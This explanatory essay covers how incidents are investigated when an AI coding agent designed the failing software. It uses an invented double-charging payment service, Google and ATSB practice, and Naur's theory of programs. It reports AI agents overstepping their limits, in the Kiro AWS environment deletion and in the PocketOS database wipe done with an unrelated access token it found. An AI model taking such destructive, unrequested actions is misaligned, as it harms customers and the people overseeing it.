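# Incident investigation when the failing system was designed by an AI

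## How incidents are investigated and what designers contribute

Incident investigation aims to find out how a system came to cause harm or lose service, mainly to prevent it from happening again. Aviation has international rules for these investigations, hospitals have borrowed methods from manufacturing, and software companies have developed their own practice. Investigators in all three fields rely on the system's designers, who know what they meant it to do and why they built it that way.

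Some software is now written by coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, write, run and change software with little step-by-step direction. When that software fails, there may be nobody who ever knew why the code was written the way it was. How much investigators lose as a result depends on what designers normally contribute to an investigation when they exist and can be reached.

### An invented incident

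The running example is an invented case. A coding agent writes a 3,000-line payment service from a one-page specification, and an engineer approves it after its tests pass. Three months later a database slows down, and responses begin to take longer than the service's 5-second timeout, after which it stops waiting and tries again.

Retrying a payment is risky because the first attempt may have gone through even though the response arrived late. The usual protection is to give every attempt at one payment the same request identifier, so that a duplicate check can recognize and drop any repeats. In this service, the code creates the identifier inside the retry loop, and nobody can say why. Each retry therefore carries a new identifier, the duplicate check misses it, and 1,200 customers pay twice.

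### Restoring service and gathering evidence

Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, a book about keeping large online services running, describes the software side in detail. Its first edition, now a decade old, covers the stages of the work one by one, and a completely rewritten second edition came out in October 2026. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) publishes its own procedure for transport investigations. It is a useful comparison because ATSB investigators arrive after the event and have no service to restore.

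Software engineers try to limit the harm from an incident before they look for its cause. For a major outage, Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of the first edition, advises them to get the system working as well as it can under the circumstances, for example by diverting traffic or switching off parts of the system. Novice pilots likewise learn to fly the airplane before troubleshooting. In the payment incident, an engineer could switch off retries without having a theory about identifiers. Some payments would then fail outright, but the double charges would stop.

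Fast recovery is a poor measure of the whole response, though. Great Circle's *The incident metrics mirage*, by a consultant on incident management, gives the example of nine incidents that last ten minutes each and one that lasts six hours. The average is 45 minutes, which is not close to the length of any of them. A target for that average also rewards teams for moving on before they understand an incident well enough to prevent a repeat.

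Responders have to preserve evidence while they restore service. Google's *Managing Incidents* lists both duties: "Stop the bleeding, restore service, and preserve the evidence for root-causing." The two conflict, because restarting a program may bring it back but erases whatever it held in memory, and every attempted repair changes the system under investigation. The chapter describes a fictional outage in which a well-meaning colleague deploys a fix without telling the engineer in charge, and the remaining servers fail. To prevent this, Google divides the roles so that an incident commander keeps a live document of what is happening and only the operations team may change the system.

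Transport investigators start work after the event is over, so they must preserve the evidence that remains. Under Annex 13, the international standard for air accident investigation, the country where the accident happened must protect the evidence and keep the aircraft in safe custody for as long as the investigation needs it, according to IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026). The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) collects wreckage, recorder data, maintenance records and data on similar occurrences. It also collects design drawings and system safety assessments, which are the designers' analyses of what could go wrong. Designers wrote these documents years earlier, so they contribute to the investigation before anyone interviews them.

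Investigators build a timeline from this material. Google's *Example Postmortem*, a model document about a fictional 66-minute failure of a Shakespeare search engine, includes an almost minute-by-minute timeline, from the news of a newly discovered sonnet to the return of normal traffic. Investigators can use a timeline to compare the first symptoms with whatever changed shortly before. This often helps them find the cause, since a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it, but it can also mislead them. In the payment incident, the database's speed changed that day, but the faulty code had been running for three months. Engineers call such a defect a latent fault, meaning one that has no effect on a running system until particular conditions arise.

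Interviews provide information that logs don't record. HPOG's *Key Stages of the Investigation Process*, an industry fact sheet, includes witness interviews in preserving evidence and adds later interviews with specialists who know the operation. In software, much of this happens in a meeting. Great Circle recommends that responders meet to reconcile their versions of events and bring up things they knew at the time but never wrote down.

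### Root causes and contributing factors

Google describes the search for causes as ordinary hypothesis testing, in which engineers propose explanations that fit the observations, then look for evidence against them or change the system and observe the result. Three aids are commonly used to come up with hypotheses.

"Five whys" is the simplest method. The investigator asks why the failure happened, then asks why of each answer, for about five rounds. In the payment incident, customers paid twice because the duplicate check missed the retries. The check missed them because each retry had a new identifier, and that happened because the code creates the identifier inside the loop. The fourth question is why the code creates it there, and it has no answer.

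A fault tree starts with the failure at the top and branches down into the events that could cause it, joined by "and" where all of them must happen and by "or" where one is enough. For example, a double charge might require a late response, a retry and a duplicate check that fails to match, all joined by "and". The analyst has to know the design fairly well to draw the tree, because any branch they don't know about will be missing.

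Psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model represents an organization's defences as slices of cheese with holes in them. An accident happens when the holes line up. For the payment service, the slices would include the tests, the engineer's approval and the duplicate check.

Five whys has drawn the most criticism. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) recommends it only for "a very superficial review of a simple problem" and rules it out as a key technique for safety incidents that arise from complex systems. ECRI's *Should We Be Asking “Why Aren’t We Questioning This Method?* (2017) reports a critic's objections from a medical journal that the method relies on off-the-cuff deduction instead of observation and that the number five is arbitrary. John Allspaw brought the criticism to software operations in Kitchen Soap's *The Infinite Hows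 (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (2014), drawing on the safety researchers Todd Conklin, Sidney Dekker and Nancy Leveson. Google still suggests five whys in its model document as a way to understand contributing factors.

The payment incident illustrates the critics' objection. An investigator could have started by asking why the service retried at all. It retried because responses were late, and they were late because the database was slow. After a few more whys, the investigation would end somewhere in database maintenance without examining the identifier. Both chains are true, and which one the investigator follows depends on the first answer that comes to mind.

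This stems from a doubt about the idea of a root cause, the factor that an investigation names as the basic one. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *The problem with root cause analysis*, object to the name because it implies that an investigation can find a single cause or a small number of them. They think timelines and five whys make this worse, since both favour a sequential story over an account of how conditions combined. Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition*, discuss major outages in which no single component fails, starting with a day in 2019 when most searches for places in Japan on Google Maps found nothing.

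The April 2026 outage of the social network Bluesky is a good case to try this on. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein worked through the company's account of it in Surfing Complexity's *Life comes at you fast*. A new internal service was sending fewer than three requests a second, but some were for 15,000 to 20,000 items each. The program that handled them opened connections to a local cache for all the items at the same time, because the requests came through the one entry point where the programmers had set no limit. Each connection takes up a numbered slot called a port. A Linux machine typically has about 28,000 ports, and each stays out of use for about a minute after its connection closes, so two big batches in quick succession could use up nearly all of them. The program then wrote a line to disk for every failed connection while part of it waited. The waiting caused the program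 to create more threads, which filled the memory until the operating system killed the program.

If the batches had not been so large, a limit had been in place, or the log writes had not been blocking, the outage probably wouldn't have happened, or would have taken a different form. Calling one of these factors the root cause means choosing where to stop investigating. Even with all this detail, Hochstein couldn't tell what had changed between Saturday, when the ports ran out and engineers got an alert, and Monday, when the site went down.

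Many researchers therefore prefer to speak of contributing factors, meaning the conditions, usually several, that helped bring the incident about. The term can still be defined strictly. ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* uses a counterfactual test, under which a factor contributed if, without it, the occurrence would probably not have happened, its consequences would probably have been less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have existed. "Probably" here means a likelihood of 66 per cent or more. If the evidence is inconclusive, or a hazard probably made no difference this time, investigators may still report it as an "other factor that increased risk".

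The third part of the definition matters most because it lets investigators work backwards link by link. For example, they might be 70 per cent confident that poor training led to a maintenance slip, and 70 per cent confident that the slip led to an engine failure. Both links pass the bureau's test. But if the two judgements are independent and training could have affected the engine in no other way, multiplying them gives only a 49 per cent probability that poor training led to the engine failure, just below the standard of proof in an Australian civil court. The bureau accepts this deliberately. ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008) argues that the method identifies more of the remote conditions that an organization can fix. It notes that investigations meant to determine responsibility generally assess each factor's connection to the accident itself, and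 it counts the distance from legal proceedings as a further advantage of the bureau's approach.

Some critics, however, told the ATSB that its model, which builds on Reason's and has five levels from the events of the occurrence up to organizational influences, biases investigators towards finding fault at the top. The ATSB replied that the model is only a source of possible factors, each of which must pass tests for existence and influence before it becomes a finding. That seems a fair but partial answer, because the choice of model still affects which factors investigators think to test. Other accident models start from how a whole organization keeps a system under control. Engineers who talk about "the root cause" often mean the defect they can repair this week, which is a sensible use of the term. In the payment incident, that defect is the line that creates the identifier, though other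 factors may also belong on the list of causes.

### Corrective actions and the postmortem

Once a group starts discussing what to build, it rarely returns to what happened. Great Circle therefore suggests leaving all discussion of corrective actions until the last fifteen minutes of a review meeting.

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, in *The Site Reliability Workbook*, describes a real incident that shows what such actions look like and resembles the payment case. Engineers were retiring a rack of machines with an automated job that erases disks. The job erased the disks, but a later step failed, so they ran it again. On the second run, the list of machines to erase came back empty because the first run had already erased them, and a bug made the job treat an empty list as "no filter" instead of "no machines". Within minutes, the job had erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide.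 Users noticed little beyond a slight slowdown, and reinstalling the machines took two days.

Google's engineers then spent several weeks adding checks to make the job idempotent, so that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. The payment service lacked this property. A similar incident three years later did far less damage, which Google credits to those corrective actions. This is only one case, and the judgement is Google's own, but the mechanism is plausible.

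According to the same chapter, an action is likely to happen if it has an owner, a priority, a tracking number and an end state that somebody can verify. "Improve monitoring" has no verifiable end state, so a better action would be "Alert when the service charges one card twice for the same order." Some actions should prevent a recurrence, and others should limit the damage if the incident does happen again. At the ATSB, by contrast, investigators identify safety issues but leave the organizations concerned to decide what to do about them. The bureau makes a formal recommendation if it remains concerned that they have not done enough.

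In software, an incident investigation is written up as a postmortem, which covers what happened, why, and what will change. Google's chapter *Postmortem Culture* tells teams to decide in advance which events require one, such as any loss of data, and to have senior engineers check that the draft is complete and its analysis deep enough. It also calls for blameless reviews, in which reviewers assume that people acted reasonably given what they knew. Google's example postmortem has sections for impact, root causes, trigger, detection, action items and timeline, and one headed "Where we got lucky".

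An ATSB report covers similar ground but separates the evidence, analysis and findings so that readers can check whether each supports the next. The ATSB gives people and organizations with direct knowledge of the event between five and 28 working days to comment on the draft. Google cites as good practice a postmortem that its engineers circulated within a week, whereas the US National Transportation Safety Board aims to finish in 12 to 24 months, according to NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. NTSB investigators may return to the manufacturer for more information during the analysis.

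### What investigators get from designers

Designers have a formal role in aviation accident investigations. ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that the "State of Design", the country with jurisdiction over the company responsible for the aircraft's design, may appoint a representative to the investigation, with advisers. In the United States, manufacturers usually join as "parties" because, according to NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024), they bring technical expertise that the agency may lack.

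Designers who take part in an investigation also have a good deal to lose from its findings, so the NTSB limits their role. Under the rules in NTSB's *The Party System*, parties help establish facts and check the factual reports for accuracy, but they take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report. They may submit proposed findings, which go on the public record, but they may not send lawyers. The rules therefore treat a designer as a source of knowledge whose conclusions need independent checking.

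The designer supplies four things, the first of which is the intended behaviour. According to Google, a useful problem report states what the system should have done as well as what it did. Without the intended behaviour, nobody can say that a fault exists. Sometimes it is obvious, since everyone agrees that customers should pay once. It is less obvious whether the payment service should have retried at all after 5 seconds, or reported an error and left the customer to decide, and a one-page specification may well not cover this.

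Designers can also explain their design rationale, which covers the reasons for their choices and the alternatives they considered and rejected. An odd piece of code may be a mistake or a deliberate fix for a problem the investigator hasn't met, and a designer who remembered the reason could quickly say which. For example, a bank's system might reject a second request that carries an identifier it has already received, and the designer might have used a fresh identifier to get around this. Moving the line out of the loop would then stop the double charges but break something else.

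Designers also know the limits of what they built, such as the loads it can't carry and the conditions they never allowed for. In aviation, safety assessments record some of these limits. In software, often only the developers know them, and outsiders guess wrong. For example, in interpreting the Bluesky outage, Hochstein first took the program's maximum of 1,000 pooled connections for a cap on how many could be open at once. In the software library he assumed Bluesky was using, that setting limits only how many idle connections the pool keeps for reuse, so a burst of 15,000 requests would open about 14,000 new ones. Surfing Complexity records that he learned this by looking into how the library works. An outsider can recover some limits without asking anybody, given the code and enough time.

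Last, designers can advise on where to look first. In Google's fictional outage of a Shakespeare search engine, the on-call engineer contacts two of the search engine's developers at 15:12. By 15:18, one of them has found an error in the logs that points to a leak and confirmed the leak in the code. The example was written for teaching, and the six-minute diagnosis is idealized.

*Effective Troubleshooting* describes a real incident in which an application on Google's App Engine platform became nearly ten times slower. One of the platform's developers noticed a suspicious pattern of database calls, and the team looked for a missing index that would explain it. The theory was wrong, since requests that never touched the database were slow too. The cause became clear only after the application's developers added measurements to their own code, which the platform's reliability team does not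 inspect. An old bug stored a new object whenever anyone visited a particular path. A security scanner had just created thousands of these objects, and the application was checking all of them on every request. A designer's theory needs testing like any other, and it helps most when it comes from the person who designed the failing part.

All this depends on what psychologists call a mental model, a working understanding of the system good enough to predict and explain what it does. Google says an engineer can troubleshoot using only a general method and first principles, and recommends this as a way to learn a system. But it finds this approach usually slower and less effective than knowing how the system should work, a conclusion based on experienced practitioners' judgement rather than measurement. In the payment incident, the obvious person to phone is the engineer who approved the change.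 That engineer can describe the tests and the specification but never decided where the identifier should go.

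## Which failures are failures of an AI's design

In the payment incident, an AI chose where to create the request identifier, and an engineer approved the result. In some other software built with AI, a person made the design choices and can explain them. Investigators therefore need to know who made the choices relevant to the failure, which matters much more than who typed the code.

### Degrees of AI design

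The payment service could have come about in at least four ways.

| Who does what | How the payment service gets built | Who can explain the identifier |
|---|---|---|
| A person designs and an AI types | An engineer decides that each payment gets one identifier, created before the first attempt, and has an AI write the code | The engineer |
| A person specifies and an AI chooses the structure | An engineer writes down how retries and duplicates must behave, and an AI decides how to arrange the program | The engineer knows the rule, but not why the code for it sits where it does |
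| An AI chooses structure and details, and a person approves | An engineer supplies one page, an AI returns 3,000 lines, and the engineer approves them after the tests pass | Nobody |
| An AI does all of it | An agent with the task of reducing failed payments writes, tests and releases the service | Nobody, and no person has read the code |

A failure counts as a failure of an AI's design if an AI made a choice that contributed to it and no person had already decided the matter. Later approval doesn't change this, because an engineer who approves 3,000 lines accepts the position of the identifier without comparing it with any other.

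The design choices in one program can come from different sources. If the one-page specification had required a 5-second timeout, a person would have chosen the timeout and the AI would have chosen the position of the identifier, and both choices would have contributed to the double charges. Asking who designed each contributing factor therefore makes more sense than asking who designed the system.

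In practice, approving a design can differ little from leaving everything to the AI. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an anonymous Amazon engineer saying that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". A company's records might still show an approval for every change.

Anthropic told Nolan in March 2026 that AI generated between 70 and 90 per cent of its code. Spotify's co-chief executive said in February that the company's best developers hadn't written a line since December. Both companies were describing themselves, Anthropic sells coding agents, and the Spotify remark covers only some of its developers. The statements are also old for this field, and the shares have probably risen since. Most importantly, they measure who produced the text, not who designed the system. Engineers at a company where AI types 90 per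 cent of the code might design nearly all of it, or almost none.

### Four kinds of failure

Press reports and incident databases tend to use "AI failure" for four different things.

A fault in an AI's design is a defect in something the AI built. It causes damage when the software runs, perhaps long after the AI finished work. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) describes a fault much like the one in the payment incident. In Hall's example, an agent adds a retry to a payment call without an idempotency key, the technical name for the shared request identifier. Hall offers this as a typical undramatic failure, not as a reported case.

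Wrong advice from an AI does harm when someone acts on it. The investigator has to find out what the AI told that person, what information the AI used, and why the advice seemed sound at the time.

An AI with access to a live system can also take a harmful action itself, such as deleting data, even if it designed no part of that system. The damage is often immediate. In these cases, the investigator looks at what the AI could access and why nothing stopped the command.

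Lastly, a system that people designed can fail while AI is in use nearby. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing division, had a large outage in October 2025, while the company was promoting AI coding tools. According to Hall, the published cause was a race condition, a defect in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. It erased the network address of a regional database service. The defect was in automation, but not in AI-written code, and Hall warns that people who blame every outage on a language model will miss the actual cause.

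The counterfactual test that Australian transport investigators use can help separate these cases. The investigator imagines a sound design in place of the AI's and leaves everything else the same. If the failure would probably still have happened, and been about as bad, the AI's design did not contribute. An incident can still fit more than one description, such as when an agent deletes a database through a tool that another AI designed badly.

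### Amazon's outages

The December 2025 outage was small, but Amazon and the press have argued about it at length. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to an AWS system, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage interrupted a customer cost calculator for 13 hours. GeekWire adds that the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter, and that a senior AWS employee called this outage and another "small but entirely foreseeable".

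Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon said a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

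These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon disputes what the cause should be called but does not address whether Kiro deleted the environment. The agent could not have deleted it if its role had been narrower, and would not have tried if it had chosen a less drastic repair. The broad role and the drastic repair both pass the counterfactual test, so both are contributing factors if the newspaper's account is right. Amazon's point about other tools is a good reason to fix the role, but it doesn't show that the agent's choice made no difference. Either way, this was a harmful action by an AI with access, and neither side describes a fault in software that Kiro had designed.

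They also disagreed about a second incident. Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened in another part of Amazon.

The March 2026 dispute concerned Amazon's shopping site, which went down for nearly six hours early that month after what the company called an erroneous "software code deployment". A briefing note for a meeting of engineers, seen by the Financial Times, described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of their characteristics. The note listed new uses of generative AI for which the company had not fully established safeguards among the contributing factors.

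Someone then reportedly removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, credits this to the Financial Times, which had viewed both versions of the document. Nolan, writing for the same magazine six days later, credits CNBC. Neither article identifies who removed the words or why. The deletion alone proves little, because a manager might delete a phrase that is embarrassing or one that a closer look at the incidents has shown to be wrong.

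Amazon said that none of the outages reviewed at the meeting involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that outage, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" because its systems had allowed a user's error to spread too far.

By Amazon's own description, that was a case of wrong advice. If an engineer made the error by following an AI tool's advice, the cause can hardly be unrelated to AI. The outdated wiki and the weak limits on the damage also contributed, and may well be the factors most worth fixing.

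The larger disagreement may arise partly because the two accounts cover different periods. Amazon's statement covers a few outages within one week, while the briefing note described a trend over months, which Roytburg dates back to the third quarter of 2025, so both could be accurate. "Gen-AI assisted changes" is also a loose term that could cover code an AI designed, code it only typed, advice it gave, or commands it ran. Neither the note nor Amazon's statement therefore shows whether an AI's design caused any of the earlier incidents.

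### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a start-up that makes software car-rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. A coding agent deleted the company's live production database, which its customers depended on. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The founder, Crane, published a first-hand account about a day later, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

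The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the staging environment, where developers try out changes, when it found mismatched credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. One request, with no confirmation step, deleted the database in nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so they were deleted too, and PocketOS had to fall back on a copy that was three months old. The next morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars.

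*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, presents Railway's version. Railway later recovered all the data. Customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but deletions through its programming interface took effect immediately. The token gave access to the whole account, the broadest level available. Crane had written that all Railway tokens were equally powerful. Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but that the steps for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Both agree that this token could do far more than manage domains.

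The agent's action was harmful and nobody had asked for it, but conditions in Railway's design made it so damaging, and neither account attributes that design to an AI. Railway could also explain the design. Abdelwahab writes that the interface had always carried out any authenticated command because customers' automated deployment scripts relied on this behaviour. Railway therefore knew what a repair had to preserve, and it kept the command and added the 48-hour delay. In the payment incident, no one could give a comparable reason for the design.

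Incident databases don't capture this difference well. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, classes the event as an AI incident because of the agent's "autonomous decision" to delete the data. That is reasonable for a database of harms involving AI, but adding up such entries would not show how often AI-designed software fails. The summary also mentions a 30-hour outage. In Crane's account, PocketOS had waited 30 hours without a clear answer about recovery, and by then its customers were working again from the old backup.

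Other well-known cases are similar. Nolan describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted the engineer Alexey Grigorev's live website and its database after a setup mistake on a new laptop led the automation to treat the real system as safe to delete. AWS helped Grigorev recover the data. In 2025 an agent from the software company Replit also deleted a user's data.

### The November 2026 bank outages

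*'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase had outages in the week of 16 November 2026. The outages came within days of a Microsoft 365 outage, a nationwide halt to flights and the failure of a National Security Agency network.

Much of the reporting blamed the outages on rushed security fixes. Banks and agencies now use AI models to find flaws in their own systems, and they hurry to fix them because attackers have similar tools. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a *Washington Sun* report in which three unnamed people said that bank executives and the NSA had given members of Congress this explanation. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team also told Forlini that botched fixes were linked to the NSA and bank outages.

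The numbers make the explanation plausible. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to a security firm cited in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Yuval Itzchakov, who runs technology at another security firm, told Reuters, the newspaper's source, that emergency fixes go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on. Forlini reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff repair flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model.

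Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused* (2026), a fact-check, rated the *Washington Sun* claim misleading because it conflicted with official explanations from the aviation regulator, JPMorgan and the NSA. It rated the wider theory, that AI-accelerated patching had caused the whole wave, unproven. The Straits Times reports that the director of national intelligence told Congress there was no sign that the outages were related. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Stanciuc cites, most of the affected organizations blamed system upgrades that went wrong. That explanation may be compatible with the patching theory, since a security fix is a kind of upgrade.

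About a week after the outages, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said that real-time AI security patching was behind the recent glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). The attribution is therefore fairly strong for that bank and weaker for the others. It is still an executive's explanation, and it reflects better on the bank than most explanations would.

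Even if the attribution is right, it doesn't make these outages failures of an AI's design, because a model that finds a real flaw is working as intended. If people wrote the fixes, for systems that people had designed, then AI contributed mainly by adding work and time pressure. If an AI wrote a fix that broke something, that would be a fault in the AI's design. Amit Shah, who heads an AI company, told Forlini of a third possibility, in which the AI may lack information about what else a repair will break, and the person who approves it sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. That would be closer to wrong advice. To decide between these, an investigator would need to know who or what wrote each failed fix, and the public explanations don't include that information.

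### Postmortems of AI-designed software

None of these prominent incidents has produced a published postmortem that traces the harm to a design choice an AI made. The closest case is a near miss that David Loker of CodeRabbit, a company that sells code review, described to Nolan. He said an AI assistant wrote code that looked valid but was based on faulty assumptions about the company's system. The code could have passed a quick review and would have brought down the live database. This sounds like a fault in an AI's design, but the account is one remark in an interview, without a timeline or a description of the assumptions.

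Companies that examine AI-written code have published counts of its defects. Nolan cites a CodeRabbit analysis of 470 proposed changes to open-source projects, in which AI-authored code had about 1.7 times as many issues as human-written code. The security firm Apiiro found roughly ten times as many security issues from developers who used AI as from those who did not. Both companies sell products that find such problems. Their figures suggest that latent faults are common but can't show how many of those faults caused incidents, or why.

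News coverage is a poor guide to how many such postmortems exist, and a worse one to how many such failures occur. One reason is that authorship records are often missing. Version control systems normally record who submitted each change. Unless the team labels AI-written code, a line that an engineer thought about for an hour looks the same as one that nobody thought about. Even a label shows only that an AI wrote the line, not whether the AI made the design choice behind it. Postmortems rarely supply this information. Google's example postmortem has no section on how the faulty code came to be written, and reviewers who want to avoid blaming people have good reason to leave authors out.

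Companies also have a stake in the answer. GeekWire points out that Amazon both uses AI coding agents and sells them to its cloud customers. Amazon reviews its incidents in an internal process called Correction of Error, so outsiders mostly see only the public statement. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) notes that Amazon published two rebuttals within three weeks when newspapers blamed AI, and Quinn could recall no such rebuttal over an ordinary outage. Quinn concludes that the company is protecting its product's reputation in a way that harms its engineers. That may be right, but a company would also want to correct a false story, and Amazon says the Financial Times corrected some of its claims.

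Others have the opposite incentive. Crane, who had contacted lawyers, had reason to stress the failings of Cursor and Railway. Companies that sell code review benefit from alarm about AI-written code, and an executive may prefer to blame an AI-driven rush rather than years of neglected maintenance.

A rough calculation shows how many failures these gaps could hide. Suppose defective code causes 100 outages a year at a company where AI writes 80 per cent of the code, the middle of Anthropic's range, and AI-written code fails as often as the rest. About 80 of the outages would involve AI-written code. If an AI had chosen the faulty detail in half of them, 40 would be failures of an AI's design. If the records revealed this in one case out of ten, the company could identify four. If it then published one postmortem in ten, the public would see one such report every two or three years. Every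 number here except the 80 per cent is invented, but the example shows that there could be many such failures even when almost none are publicly reported.

Timing probably skews the count as well. When an agent deletes a database in nine seconds, everyone involved knows that an AI did it. A latent fault like the one in the payment service has no such obvious link to an AI, and investigators rushing a postmortem could easily blame the slow database instead.

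## What is missing when nobody has a mental model of the design

After the payment incident, an investigator can still read the code, the one-page specification, the tests and the logs. But nobody at the company could have predicted that a slow database would make customers pay twice, and nobody can quickly say what else the service might do when something goes wrong. A person who could do both would have a mental model of the service. How much the lack of a mental model hinders an investigation depends on what such a model adds to the written material and on how well people understand the systems they build themselves.

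### Models, code, documents and reasons

Researchers use the term "mental model" loosely. *Mental Models Concepts for System Dynamics Research* (Doyle and Ford, 1997) quotes an older complaint that the term's proponents "seem to have somewhat different views". For an investigator, it is enough that someone can usually predict and explain what the system does, even if their model doesn't cover everything. An engineer may have a good model of how a service retries payments and almost none of how it issues refunds.

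Source code determines exactly what a program does, but a reader still has to work out the consequences. Anyone at the company could have read the line that creates the identifier. To see the danger, they had to connect it with the timeout, the duplicate check and the possibility that the first payment had already gone through. Documentation contains what its writer thought worth recording, and it goes out of date when someone changes the code without updating the document.

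Design rationale is easy to mistake for a mental model because the same person often has both. An engineer who has run the payment service for a year might know that late responses cause double charges, but not why the code creates the identifier inside the loop. Or the files might include a note explaining that the bank rejects repeated identifiers, while nobody at the company can predict how the service behaves when the database slows down. An investigator needs a mental model to find the cause. Whoever repairs the service also needs the rationale, or needs to know that there wasn't one.

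### Naur's theory of the program

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) made the classic argument for putting understanding first. He argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers gain, which he called their theory of the program, and that program text and documents are secondary. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who used it to mean that a person can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

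In Naur's account, programmers who have a theory of a program can do three things that go beyond anything they could write down. They can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, justify why each part is the way it is, and see how a new demand resembles something the program already does, so that a change fits the existing design. The payment service went wrong in how its parts corresponded to the world. One identifier should stand for one customer's decision to pay, and a programmer who kept that in mind would be unlikely to create a new identifier for every retry.

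One of Naur's two cases concerns fault diagnosis in a system for monitoring industrial production, with about 200,000 lines of code in each installation. The producer's fault-finding programmers had worked on the system full time for several years, starting while it was still being designed. They diagnosed faults almost entirely from what they knew and the annotated program text, and they couldn't think of any other documentation that would help them. The programmers who ran particular installations had full documentation and guidance but still regularly got into difficulties. The fault-finders traced these difficulties to misunderstandings of the documentation and cleared them up easily.

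In the other case, a group of programmers extended a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run) that another group had written. The new group had the compiler's full text, its documentation and the original group's advice. Even so, several of the new group's major proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and would have spoiled the design with patches. The original group spotted these problems instantly. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's guidance. About ten years later, the original design was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

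Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it keeps running and producing useful results. He called it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from documentation alone, and advised new teams to discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh. By Naur's definition, the payment service was dead from the start because no team ever had its theory.

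The evidence is thin for such a strong conclusion. Naur drew both cases from his own experience or from people with first-hand contact, and he measured nothing. The people who had the theory had also spent a long time with the program, so we can't tell from these cases how much they learned by designing it and how much from long experience with it. The difference matters here because engineers can also gain long experience with a program that an AI designed.

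An investigator can also manage with less than Naur wanted to preserve. He accepts that a new team may, with some effort, arrive at a theory that differs from the original. A different theory is good enough for finding a cause if it predicts the failure, but it is a poor guide to the original designer's reasons.

Naur thought only people could have a theory of a program, because having one depends on recognizing similarities that no set of rules can capture. His argument fits the software of 1985 better than today's coding agents, which don't work from hand-written rules and can answer questions about code at length. An investigator can ask the AI that designed the payment service to explain it, but would need to check the answers. Even if the AI had something like a theory while it worked, no person at the company did.

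### Lost, scattered and never formed

A company can be without a usable model for quite different reasons, and they leave the investigator with different things to try.

Sometimes a person had a mental model of the design, but the company lost it when that person left. The Therac-25, a Canadian radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. One programmer wrote its software over several years and left the manufacturer in 1986, before the accidents ended. The safety researchers Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found that lawyers in a related suit could not get information about this programmer from the company. But investigators can at least try to trace a person who has left, and anything that person wrote down came from someone who understood the system.

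An engineer's mental model of a large system usually covers only part of it, and starts to go out of date as soon as a colleague changes something. In the slow App Engine application, for instance, the platform's developers and the application's developers each knew only their own side. Woods's *STELLA* (2017) reports on a workshop where about 20 experts from different companies compared incidents and their postmortems. Pooling accounts like this is also useful within one company, where a review meeting can combine the engineers' partial models.

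In the payment incident, nobody ever formed a mental model of the design. The investigator can't trace a former colleague who had one, or hold a meeting to assemble one from what several people know. The investigator may take a while to discover this, because the engineer who approved the change may believe they understand it.

People can close this gap over time, because they also form mental models of systems by running and repairing them. But operators learn much less from a service that runs for three months without failing, as the payment service did, than from one that fails every month. When the service does fail, they suddenly need a model they have had little chance to form.

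### Diagnosing an unfamiliar system

The worry about AI design rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Someone who diagnoses a failure needs a mental model of the design that failed.
2. Human designers ordinarily have such a model and pass it on.
3. When an AI designs a system, no person has one.

If these premises are all true, investigations of AI-designed systems will take longer and miss more. But every premise needs some qualification, which weakens the conclusion.

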